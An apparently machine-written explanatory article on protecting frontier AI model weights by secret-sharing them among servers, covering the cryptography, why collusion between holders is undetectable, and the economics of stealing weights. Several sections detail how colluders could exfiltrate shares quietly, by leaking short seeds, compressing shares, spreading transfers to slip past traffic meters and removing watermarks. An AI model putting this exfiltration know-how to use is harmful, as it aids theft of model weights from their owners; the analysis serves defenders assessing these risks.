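# Can Servers That Hold Shares of a Frontier AI Model Be Trusted Not to Collude?

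## Splitting model weights among servers that must not collude

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training. A large language model has billions or more, and anyone with a copy can run or modify the model without the developer's permission. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, described weights as the product of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them.

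A developer may want other companies to run its model. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the usual motives with a hospital that has trained a diagnostic model. A cloud provider offers cheap capacity that grows with demand, patients get their answers faster, and the hospital can go offline once it has uploaded the model. But a host running a model in the ordinary way has to load the weights, which lets it copy them.

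Cryptography lets a model's owner split every weight into random-looking pieces, called shares, and give each share to a different organisation, called a holder. The holders then compute the model's answers together, using methods known as secure multi-party computation (MPC), without any of them seeing a weight. The protection lasts only as long as the holders keep their shares apart. Whether they would do so with a frontier model, one of the most capable and valuable of its day, depends more on companies, governments and intruders than on mathematics, though the mathematics determines exactly what the holders must not do.

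### One weight, two shares

These protocols work with whole numbers, so the owner multiplies each weight by 256 and stores a weight of 0.75 as 192. All arithmetic is modulo 65,536, so numbers run from 0 to 65,535 and then wrap round to 0. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers. A weight of −0.5 becomes −128, which is stored as 65,408.

To split the weight, 192, the owner draws the first share at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 65,535, with every value equally likely. Suppose it is 51,234. The second share is 192 − 51,234, or −51,042, plus 65,536 to bring it back into that range, which gives 14,494. Adding the two shares gives 65,728, and subtracting 65,536 recovers 192.

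Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. The owner drew 51,234 without looking at the weight. The other share does depend on the weight, but for any given weight each possible draw produces a different second share, so the second share is also equally likely to take any value. To the server holding 51,234, a partner share of 14,494 would mean the weight is 0.75, and one of 14,174 would mean it is −0.5. Every weight the system can represent matches exactly one partner share, and the holder has no reason to favour any of them, so more computing power would not help. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction with 64-bit numbers, a more practical size, and puts 16 of the bits after the binary point.

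The method extends to any number of holders. The owner draws all the shares but one at random and sets the last so that the shares add up to the weights. In this all-of-n scheme, four of five holders together know as little about the weights as one does alone. But any one of the five can stop the model by going offline.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, found a way for fewer holders to suffice. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general t points fix a curve of degree t − 1. The owner picks a random curve that passes through the secret at x = 0 and gives each holder the height of the curve at some other point. Suppose the owner wants any two of three holders to be able to recover the 192. It picks the line 192 + 40,000x and works modulo 65,537, because the modulus must be prime. The holders at x = 1, 2 and 3 get 40,192, 14,655 and 54,655. Any two of them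 can work out the line and recover 192. One holder alone can't narrow down the secret, because a line runs through its point and each possible secret, and all of those lines are equally likely.

The threshold, t, is the number of shares needed to rebuild the model. A lower threshold keeps the service running through more failures but gives conspirators more ways to succeed. With five holders and a threshold of three, any of ten different trios could rebuild the model, while in the all-of-n scheme only all five holders together could. Shamir had in mind cryptographic keys and company cheques that need three executives to sign. He thought the method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and much of its protection against collusion depends on whether the holders of a frontier model would fit that description.

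### Running the model without rebuilding it

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results. Addition requires no extra steps. If two holders each have a share of two numbers, each adds its own two shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying by a number that everybody knows is just as easy, since each holder multiplies its own share by that number.

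Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. The weight is split into w₀ + w₁ and the input into x₀ + x₁, with one holder having w₀ and x₀ and the other having w₁ and x₁. The product contains the terms w₀x₁ and w₁x₀, and neither holder has both factors of either term. The standard remedy, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. A dealer draws two random numbers a and b, multiplies them to get c, and gives each holder a share of all three. The three numbers are called a multiplication triple.

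Suppose the weight is the 192 from before and the input is 3, and the dealer happened to draw a = 1,000 and b = 50, so that c = 50,000. The holders then go through these steps:

1. Each holder subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, and its share of b from its share of the input.
2. They exchange the results, and both learn the masked values d = 192 − 1,000 = −808 and e = 3 − 50 = −47. Since a and b are random and neither holder knows them, d and e reveal nothing about the weight or the input.
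3. The weight equals a + d and the input equals b + e, so their product is c + d·b + e·a + d·e. Each holder computes its share of this from its shares of a, b and c, and one of them adds d·e.

The shares now add up to 50,000 − 40,400 − 47,000 + 37,976 = 576. Dividing by 256 gives 2.25, which is 0.75 times 3. Neither holder has seen 0.75, 3 or 2.25.

Each mask must be used for only one value, because two values hidden behind the same mask reveal the difference between them (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026, *FuseFSS*). A running model therefore needs a steady supply of fresh randomness, and security also depends on whoever produces it. Pentyala and colleagues assume a dealer that colludes with neither server. When the weights are the secret, protecting them depends on that assumption: both holders see d, which is the weight minus a, and the dealer knows a, so the dealer and either holder can together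 recover the weight. Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *P2RAG*, a system for searching private documents, that the data owner could act as dealer. This would also suit a model owner, which already knows the weights, but the owner would have to keep supplying triples for as long as the model answered queries. Other protocols let the holders generate triples among themselves.

Some steps in a network are neither additions nor multiplications. A common one is checking whether a number is negative, which no holder can do from its own share because any share is compatible with either sign. These steps require further exchanges or other cryptographic tools, and they are much of the reason MPC is slow.

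Published systems differ in whether they hide the model or only the user's input. Ma and colleagues, who work on language models, treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Pentyala and colleagues do the same in their main system, where the secret is a candidate drug. Public weights greatly reduce the computation needed, because the servers multiply by known numbers instead of secret ones. Other systems do the extra computation to hide the model too. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) splits the parameters of a pool of small language models between two servers, and Li and Zhang hide a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model.

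### What the holders must not do

The non-collusion assumption is that no group of holders large enough to rebuild the weights will pool its shares or fall under one party's control. In an all-of-n scheme, at least one holder must stay out of any collusion or common control. With a threshold of t, no single party may ever control more than t − 1 shares. Li and Zhang call the assumption "inherent" to two-server protocols like theirs. Anyone who has both servers' shares can recover each weight by adding its two shares.

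Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova (2011) formally defined non-collusion in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*. The usual definition of security in MPC assumes a single adversary, which they call "monolithic", that controls every dishonest party and sees everything those parties see. If it controls all the parties, it knows every secret and the definition guarantees nothing. Kamara and colleagues therefore added separate adversaries, each of which controls at most one party, sees only what that party sees and shares no information with the others. Under their definition, a protocol is secure if each of these adversaries learns no more than the protocol allows. They also distinguished messages sent as part of the protocol from messages sent before it starts or after it ends, and assumed that the adversaries send each other none of the second kind. The model therefore does not cover an operator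 who hands another a hard drive outside the protocol. Kamara and colleagues said they were describing parties that are unwilling or unable to collude, and left it to others to prevent collusion. A security proof of this type assumes non-collusion and provides no evidence for it.

In practice the assumption can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

**The holders choose to pool their shares.** Two companies decide the model is worth more to them than their contracts with the owner, so one sends its shares to the other, or both send theirs to a third party.

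**Someone forces them to.** A government could order each holder to hand over its share. Even if the holders are honest and unwilling, the result is the same as if they had chosen to collude.

**One intruder controls them all.** A hacker breaks into every holder, or into something they all depend on, such as a supplier's software, without the holders' agreement or knowledge. The intruder can copy the shares at different times, because a share copied in March still combines with one copied in September to reveal the secret. To counter this, Shamir proposed regularly replacing the shares while keeping the secret the same. In the additive scheme, the holders could add 7,000 to one share and subtract it from the other, giving 58,234 and 7,494, which still sum to 192. An old share combined with a new one would then no longer reveal the secret. Refreshing shares doesn't stop holders from pooling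 them by choice or under orders, since they can hand over shares from the same day.

Most cryptographic protocols that withstand cheating are designed to stop servers from deviating from their instructions, not from pooling their shares. A semi-honest server follows every instruction but studies what it sees, while a malicious one may do anything, including sending false results. Li and Zhang protect against a malicious server with a secret number A that only the client knows. With each answer, the servers must also produce A times that answer, which they can compute from an encrypted copy of A, and a tampered answer fails the check. The check works against one malicious server. Two servers that have pooled their shares have no reason to tamper with answers, so they can pass every check and still keep the model. This is passive collusion, and it can't be detected from the protocol's own traffic.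 Li and Zhang mention stronger techniques that would catch false answers even if all the servers conspired, but the owner would still have lost the weights.

Protection against malicious holders stops a single cheating holder from tricking the others into leaking information, but it does not help once enough holders pool their shares to reach the threshold.

### How protocol designers defend the assumption

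Papers on MPC usually justify non-collusion in a paragraph or less. The oldest list of reasons cited here is from Kamara and colleagues in 2011. They wrote that collusion may be infeasible or too expensive, or that the law, physical barriers or conflicting interests may prevent it. For intruders, they added that different attackers may have compromised different parties and have no capacity or opportunity to reach the same system. For example, a piece of malware may be spreading through one network while a dedicated hacker is in another.

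Fifteen years later Ming and colleagues repeated that list and added two commercial examples. The messaging service Signal runs its account-recovery system on protected hardware from different makers, so that no single maker has to be trusted. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers a wallet service that divides control between its own server and the customer's device. The Coinbase case is favourable because one of the two parties owns the money at stake. A model owner could similarly hold a share itself, and Pentyala and colleagues suggest that the two servers might belong to the model owner and an independent organisation. In an all-of-n scheme, the outside holders could then never rebuild the model without the owner. But the owner would have to run its own servers for every query, which is much of what it wanted to avoid.

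The most common defence of the assumption that servers won't collude is that cloud companies compete with each other. Li and Zhang propose placing the two halves of a model with Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and add that neither company would need to know the other was involved. This is possible because the servers in their protocol never communicate. If the servers had to exchange masked values for each multiplication, someone would at least have to relay the traffic to keep them from learning about each other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Pura*, a face-recognition system, argue that rival providers have "no incentive to collude" because doing so would put their own business at risk. Phan (2019), in *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data*, concedes that two non-colluding servers are "perhaps unrealistic in many domains", but defends them for the public logs that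 browsers use to check websites' security certificates. The operators of those logs might be competitors, such as Google and Symantec, that would lose a commercial advantage by sharing the data they collect. That argument does not carry over well to weights, because browsing data is valuable to the company that holds it, while a share of a model is worthless without the other shares.

A second argument that servers will not collude is that collusion creates evidence against them. In *MORSE*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that if one server reveals its shares to the other, the recipient has proof of a data leak and can invoke privacy law against the leaker, then take its customers. Each server can foresee this, they argue, so neither reveals its shares first. Xu and colleagues make much the same argument, but the two papers have four authors in common and hardly count as separate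 opinions. In *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on reputation. Their participants are institutions such as hospitals and banks, which jointly query a language model over their private records, with the data scrambled rather than secret-shared. They argue that collusion would leave traces such as unusual communications and would expose each party to the "catastrophic risk of being reported or audited by the other". The argument in *MORSE* assumes one leaker and one innocent recipient. It is less clear what happens when both servers have handed something over and neither can report the other without confessing.

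Several of these defences appeal to the law, usually privacy law. Mao and colleagues cite HIPAA, the American statute on medical records, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. These laws protect the people whom data describe, so the owner of a stolen model would more likely have to rely on its contracts and on trade-secret law. A footnote in *Access Control for Information-Theoretically Secure Key-Document Stores* (2025) also cites jurisdictional boundaries, along with financial incentives, regulation and the use of several clouds.

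Nearly all of these reasons apply only to holders that choose to pool their shares. Rivalry, reputation and fear of exposure do not restrain an intruder or a company obeying an order. Only the remark about uncoordinated attackers deals with intrusion, and it holds for attackers who want different things. An attacker who wants one particular model has good reason to target each of its holders. Jurisdictional boundaries are the only item that might hinder a government, and the footnote does not explain how.

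The servers in these papers also protect things that would be less useful to them than frontier weights. *Pura* protects face data, *P2RAG* protects documents and search prompts, and Phan's system protects information about which websites people visit. Such data can be sensitive, and some of it could be sold, but a large cloud company that obtained a stranger's facial measurements would gain little compared with what it could lose. Li and Zhang do protect a model, but it is a decision tree of the sort a hospital might use for diagnosis, and Amazon or Microsoft would have little use for it. A holder could use frontier weights itself. The companies with enough hardware to act as holders include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which develop and sell their own AI models.

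## What traces pooled shares leave

A holder that could use the weights itself would be less likely to pool shares if it expected the owner to find out. The owner can't detect pooling from the computation, because the holders answer queries exactly as they did before. Any evidence has to come from the transfer of shares, the people involved, or what somebody later does with the model.

### Why auditing the computation finds nothing

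At each step of an MPC protocol, a holder computes its next message from its share, its random numbers and the messages it has received so far, which together make up its "view". The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018) notes that several semi-honest parties may be "pooling their views together". The standard definition of semi-honest therefore allows for collusion between parties who follow the protocol.

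In the earlier example, two holders exchanged the masked values −808 and −47 to multiply 0.75 by 3. If one had emailed its share to the other beforehand, the masked values and the answer, 2.25, would have been the same. A complete recording of the messages and answers from the computation would therefore be identical in both cases. An auditor who thought collusion was 10% likely before seeing the recording should still think so afterward, however long the recording is.

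A check such as Li and Zhang's can catch tampering because tampering changes the answers, but it would not detect that a share had been copied, since a copied share still produces correct answers.

Copying a share doesn't disturb the original either. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (Prost, 2026) observes that a secret in computer memory can be copied "perfectly, silently and without bound", and proposes storing secrets in the microscopic relief of a glass disc instead. Digitising one side of the disc would take an estimated one to ten hours in a laboratory and leave signs of tampering. The design is untested, and by the paper's figures one side would yield only about 74 megabytes. It wouldn't suit model shares in any case, because a holder needs its share in ordinary memory to compute with it.

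In *More is Merrier*, Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) study collusion in private information retrieval (PIR), a technique for fetching a database entry without any server learning which one. They conclude that the problem is "impossible to solve within the PIR protocol" because servers can collude over channels that nobody observes. They also assume that any one server could have fabricated the record of such a conversation, so the others can deny that it took place. Their remedy, which is outside the protocol, is to pay colluders to report each other.

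### What has to move

*CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's software for running machine learning under MPC, stores each number in 64 bits, or 8 bytes. At that size, one share of a trillion-parameter model takes up 8 terabytes. If there are two holders, one must get its 8 terabytes to the other. This takes about 107 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 11 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. The first holder could also copy its share to a hard drive and have someone deliver it.

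Compression works by finding patterns, so it can shrink plain weights but not random data. Developers often store weights at 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes for the same model, and thieves can compress them much further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to recover lost performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. They describe this as 16-fold compression. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would shrink to 125 gigabytes and cross the 10-gigabit connection in 100 seconds.

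Colluders can undo much of the 64-fold increase in data that splitting the weights seems to cause, because they know roughly how large a weight can be. In the earlier example, 192 was split into shares of 51,234 and 14,494 on a range of 65,536 numbers. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, a stored weight can take only 512 values, so each holder needs only the remainder of its share after division by 512. The remainders, 34 and 158, add up to 192, and the sender transmits 9 bits instead of 16. For 64-bit shares with 16 bits after the binary point, the same method needs 17 bits per weight, or 2.1 terabytes in all, which takes 28 minutes to send. Colluders willing to lose some precision could also drop the lowest bits. At 8 bits per weight, the transfer is 1 terabyte and takes 13 minutes. Two holders therefore need to move at most 8 terabytes between them, and an owner who relied on that figure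 would overestimate the obstacle.

Stealing the weights is much harder for an outsider than for a holder. Brown and colleagues model an intruder who has broken into a server running a 1.8-trillion-parameter model and must hide the weights in replies to 200,000 fake accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, their assumptions imply that the theft would take about 118 days without compression and under four days with 32-fold compression. They exclude attackers who can plug in a USB drive. A holder can plug in any device and controls its own network, so it faces neither limit.

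*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because terabyte-scale files are hard to smuggle out and impossible to memorise or pass on by word of mouth. Whether the same is true of shares depends on how the owner generated the random numbers used to make them.

### When a few dozen bytes are enough

Sending every holder terabytes of random numbers takes a lot of bandwidth, so many protocols send a seed instead, a short random string, often 16 or 32 bytes, that a pseudorandom generator expands into as many numbers as needed. No feasible computation can distinguish the output from true randomness. In the simplest arrangement, described in *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the owner gives a seed to every holder but one, and gives the last holder a full list of numbers chosen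 so that all the shares add up to the secret.

With two holders, one then has 8 terabytes and the other has a seed of perhaps 32 bytes. To pool, the second holder sends the seed to the first, which regenerates the missing share and adds it to its own. The seed is 64 characters when written out, short enough to read over the telephone. With five holders, four seeds totaling 128 bytes would be enough. Against a single curious holder, this protects the model about as well as true randomness, provided the generator is unbreakable. But colluders no longer need to transfer a share of several terabytes, which was the only physically large part of colluding.

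The masks used in multiplication can have the same weakness even if the shares are truly random. Both servers see each weight w masked as d = w − a, and each holds one piece of the mask a. In *Chameleon* (2018), a helper prepares the multiplication triples and sends each server a seed from which it generates its pieces of the masks. One server also receives a list of numbers that makes the products correct. If either server reveals its seed, the other can work out every mask. In the worked example, learning that a was 1,000 turns the masked value −808 back into 192. Servers that had kept the masked values could recover the whole model this way without sending any part of their shares.

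Seed expansion is routine in MPC. In *CrypTen*, the parties first generate pseudorandom numbers that sum to zero, and the party that owns the secret value adds that value to its number. Every other party's share is then just the generator's output. In docs.rs' *prio 0.17.0* library, a share is either a full list of numbers, typically for a server called the leader, or a seed, typically for a helper. The library implements protocols from the IETF's *VDAF* (2026), a draft internet standard for collecting statistics without exposing any individual's data. Designers of such systems assume that servers won't collude, so they have little reason to avoid seeds just to make colluding servers transfer more data.

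Avoiding seeds mostly takes more bandwidth and storage, because the owner has to send each holder a full list. It does this once for each version of the model, sending a total of 16 terabytes instead of 8 for two holders, or 40 instead of 8 for five. Sending the masks on the weights in full adds another 8 terabytes per holder, also only once. *Chameleon* needs six numbers per multiplication without seeds, three for each server, and only one with them, but Knott and colleagues apply the method to whole matrices, so each weight needs only one mask, which can stay in place for as long as the weight does. The masks on users' inputs change with every query and must also be sent in full, but there are far fewer of them. The owner can still use a pseudorandom generator to make all these numbers, provided that no holder ever receives a seed.

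This seems well worth it for a frontier model. It forces colluders to move something large enough for others to notice, though it doesn't prevent pooling.

### Traffic records and people

Records of outbound traffic would show which holder sent data to which, how much, and when, and could reveal the transfer within hours. They wouldn't show what the data were, since the colluders would encrypt them, and they would show nothing useful if the colluders only had to send a seed. The suspects would also hold the records. Brown and colleagues' defender caps the flow out of its servers and inspects every packet to catch a thief, but a colluding holder would be inspecting its own traffic. Even willing defenders miss a great deal. IAPS notes that Chinese state-backed hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years.

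Holders also exchange enormous amounts of data during normal operation. In *PUMA* (2023), three servers ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and exchanged 1.794 gigabytes to produce one token. At that rate, the traffic for about 4,500 tokens, a few pages of text, would equal an 8-terabyte share. Nobody has measured the traffic for a frontier model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. For a model of 70 billion, it projects gigabytes of traffic per token and terabytes for a one-time setup, so a stolen share could be mistaken for another round of setup.

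An owner with its own meter on the line would do better. The size of MPC messages normally depends on the length of the query and not on the secret values, so the owner can calculate how many bytes the holders should exchange and look for an excess. Eight extra terabytes in one afternoon would stand out. Spread over 30 days, however, the transfer needs only 25 megabits per second, a quarter of one percent of a 10-gigabit connection, and retransmitted packets could easily account for that. In some protocols, one holder also chooses random numbers and sends them to another. It could instead send encrypted pieces of its share, which look just as random, without changing the total. The meter would also miss a share that someone copied to a hard drive and carried out by hand.

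People are probably a better source. An insider can say who took part and what they took, and may have messages to prove it, but might come forward the next day, ten years later or never. With seeds, the only people who need to know might be one administrator at each of two holders. Using the model afterwards takes many more staff, but they need not know where it came from. Organisations that discover a leak don't always report it. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A holder whose own employee had leaked a share would have more to lose by reporting it.

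### What a recovered share proves

If the owner finds one of its shares, perhaps offered for sale, it will recognise the share because it made it. Convincing a court is harder. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021) point out in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* that under ordinary secret sharing the owner knows every share, so the accused holder can reply that the owner produced the evidence itself. This weakens the argument by Deng and colleagues that a server which reveals its share gives the other server proof of the leak, because that proof might satisfy the owner, who knows that it didn't leak the share, without satisfying a judge.

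Goyal and colleagues propose a scheme in which each holder obtains its share through a joint computation with the owner, so the owner never learns the whole share. If a buyer collects shares and the owner obtains both the collected material and the buyer's tools, a tracing procedure can name a guilty holder and produce evidence for a judge. The owner can't use the procedure to frame an innocent holder. The construction requires a threshold of at least four, so it can't be used in the two- and three-server systems that dominate the literature.

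Tracing also has a limit that matters more here, which is that it works only while the holders that pool directly are too few to rebuild the secret and need a buyer to collect the rest. Once they reach the threshold, they can rebuild it themselves, and tracing "becomes meaningless". *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work and likewise covers cases where fewer servers than the threshold are corrupt. Traceable shares would therefore help against an outsider who recruits holders one at a time, but not against two cloud companies that deal with each other directly in a two-holder scheme.

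### Watermarks and suspicious progress

If the rebuilt model turns up, a watermark in its weights can show where it came from. Brown and colleagues tested one designed for stolen models. They added error-correcting bits to a 128-bit message giving the time and place of origin, then spread the result as tiny changes across randomly chosen weights in one layer. Embedding it took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might. Fewer than 3% of the embedded bits changed, and the error correction recovered the full message.

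They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The fine-tuning was also light compared with the billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model. A thief could also train a new model to imitate the stolen one's answers, and a mark placed in the original weights would not carry over.

A watermark also identifies less when the model is split. An owner that gives each data centre a separately marked copy can tell which copy leaked. Holders of shares have only one model, and anyone who rebuilds it gets the same mark. In an all-of-n scheme, the mark shows that every holder's share was used, though an intruder may have stolen some of them. If any three of five holders can rebuild the model, any of the ten possible trios might be responsible. If the owner also keeps a marked copy, the holders can blame the owner.

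The owner can at least narrow down when the shares were pooled by changing the model's mark every month. Holders can add a correction to their shares without communicating with each other, so the owner could send each of them a small one that replaces the old mark with a new one. But colluders who rebuilt the model in two different months could compare the versions to find the weights that had changed, which might help them remove the marks.

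Reading a watermark of this kind requires the suspect's weights, which a thief exposes by publishing the stolen model but not by running it privately. If the thief sells access, the owner may be able to look for a fingerprint, a feature the model already had. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered a model's exact final layer using only queries. If a suspect's service reveals enough detail for this, the owner could compare that layer with its own. A close match would be strong evidence of copying, but like the watermark it would not show which holders were involved. It would also come only after the thief had put the model to use, possibly months after the transfer.

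A sudden jump in a rival's capabilities is much weaker evidence. It points to one company, which may have bought the weights without holding a share, and it could have an innocent explanation, such as a better training method or newly hired staff. It might lead the owner to investigate or a court to order an inspection of the rival's weights, where a watermark could show whether they were copied. A thief that already develops good models could pass off the gain as its own work, and a government using the model for intelligence might never reveal the gain.

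### How often hidden collusion comes to light

Nobody has data on how often holders of secret shares get caught colluding. Price-fixing cartels are a rough comparison, because they are also agreements that companies have good reason to hide. The economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that an American cartel had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of being caught in any given year. In 2008, Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal put the figure at about 13 percent for the European Union. Both estimates are based only on cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so they are upper limits for cartels in general.

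If the chance of detection were 15 percent a year, colluders would have a 72 percent chance of going unnoticed for two years and a 44 percent chance of going unnoticed for five. By then, newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one, and the colluders would already have had most of the benefit from it.

The comparison with cartels is loose. Cartel members have to keep meeting, agreeing on prices and checking on each other, while their customers see the results every day. Two share holders may need only a single transfer of under two hours, and they never have to discuss it again. Authorities also offer leniency to cartel members who confess, and share holders would have no such offer unless somebody created one. On the other hand, the victims of price fixing are often numerous and lose little each, while the owner of a frontier model has a lot at stake and a short list of suspects.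 For a one-off transfer between holders that keep the model to themselves, a yearly chance of detection well below 13 percent seems more likely than one above it.

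## What a share holder gains and risks by colluding

Even a small chance of getting caught gives collusion an expected cost. Let p be the chance that the collusion is discovered, and L the amount the holder would then lose through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. A holder that cares only about money will collude if it gains more than p times L. If p is 5%, which is plausible for a one-off transfer, and L is $20 billion, the holder would have to gain more than $1 billion.

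A holder can gain by using the weights or by selling its share. A buyer has to cover p times L for every holder it recruits, so it will look for the cheapest set that can rebuild the weights. Suppose five holders would accept $200 million, $400 million, $1 billion, $1 billion and $3 billion. If all five shares are needed, the buyer pays at least $5.6 billion. If any three are enough, it pays $1.6 billion and never approaches the other two holders. Adding an expensive sixth holder would raise the price if every share were needed, but not if any three were still enough.

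Larger conspiracies also cost more per member. If each member has an independent 5% chance of giving everyone away, p is about 10% with two members and 23% with five. Five firms with $20 billion each to lose would then want about $4.5 billion each, or $22.6 billion in total. If p stayed at 5% regardless of size, they would want $5 billion in total.

Much of L is future business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Suppose one host receives a quarter of that and keeps 20% as profit, which is $2 billion a year. If the host expects the business to continue indefinitely and discounts future profits at 10% a year, losing the customer would cost it $20 billion. If it expects the customer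 to leave in a year, the loss is about $2 billion and its price falls to $100 million, so an owner that plans to drop a holder should probably not say so early.

### One share alone is worthless

A holder that hands over its share gets nothing from the model unless enough others do the same. Two holders that both want to pool their shares might still not do it, because each would be taking a risk before knowing whether the other will follow. Whoever receives the other's share first can also keep its own and run the model alone.

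*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* analyses this problem for parties that would each most like to learn the secret alone, but would rather everyone learned it than no one. In its scheme for three parties, private coin tosses decide who sends a share in each round. A party due to send can't tell whether the other two are also sending. If it holds back when the others aren't sending, they notice and stop, and nobody learns the secret. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 10, learning it together is worth 6, and failure is worth nothing. With fair coins, holding back succeeds half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, which is less than the 6 from cooperating.

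An outside buyer risks being overcharged by the last holder to sell. If two holders share a model worth $5 billion to the buyer, the first to sell might accept $1 billion. The other share is then worth the full $5 billion to the buyer, and its holder can ask for almost all of that. A buyer who foresees this will pay only on receiving both shares, which requires a deal that both sides can enforce, such as the bribery contract between two clouds in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017). A threshold scheme weakens the last holder's position, because a buyer who has two shares and needs any one of three others can take the lowest offer.

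Many security proofs assume that attackers will stop one share short of the number they need. This is odd, because attackers that close are "highly motivated" to get the last one, as *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) points out. The paper treats holders as profit-seekers who compare what they earn honestly with what they could take by colluding. In one of its examples, 250 participants generate the winning number for a lottery that raises 1,000,000, and each earns 1,000 for the work. If 226 of them collude, they can take the whole pot, or about 4,400 each.

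Each colluder can keep a full copy of a model, whereas they would have to divide a lottery prize. But two firms selling the same stolen model would push down each other's prices, so two copies together are worth less than twice as much as a single one.

### What the weights would earn a thief

Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Some frontier models probably cost less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million.

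Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A thief who stole the weights would get the product of that work, but not the methods for making the next model.

Revenue from customers is a better guide to the value of the weights. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it made an operating loss. A thief could collect only a fraction of that revenue, because few large companies would knowingly buy access to a stolen model, and the thief would need a lot of hardware to serve them.

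A share holder that stole the model by colluding would also have to sell its work quickly, because the price would keep falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For a newly reached score, the cost falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. If the thief sold the same amount of work each quarter at the market price, it would collect 92% of its lifetime revenue in the first year if prices fell 13-fold a year, and 80% if they fell fivefold.

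Profits would disappear sooner. Suppose a company takes in $850 million from a stolen model in the first quarter, a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue, and spends half of that running the model, leaving a profit of $425 million. If the price is 47% lower the next quarter and running costs haven't changed, it makes about $25 million. After that it loses money, so its total profit from the theft is roughly $450 million. If the price fell 66% instead, it would lose money from the second quarter. Cheaper chips would keep the model profitable somewhat longer. A company able to sell four times as much would make four times the profit, but would also attract more attention.

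Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, that is only a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. Several flagship open releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so weights stolen before release could give a longer lead over open models.

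A few months' lead can still be worth a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Yet customers kept paying Anthropic billions of dollars a month. Some of that money was for reliability and support, which a thief would struggle to offer.

### Copying a model through its answers

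A company can acquire a rival model's capabilities without its weights by sending the model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory saying that six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, had distilled American models, extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The firms got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. According to the agencies, distillation gave the firms "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs.

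Ten billion tokens of data would cost only $250,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. The company still has to train its own model, which ends up somewhat behind the frontier. The agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which by Raschka's measure was 95 days behind the frontier at launch. But the company can sell its model openly and doesn't have to trust any co-conspirators.

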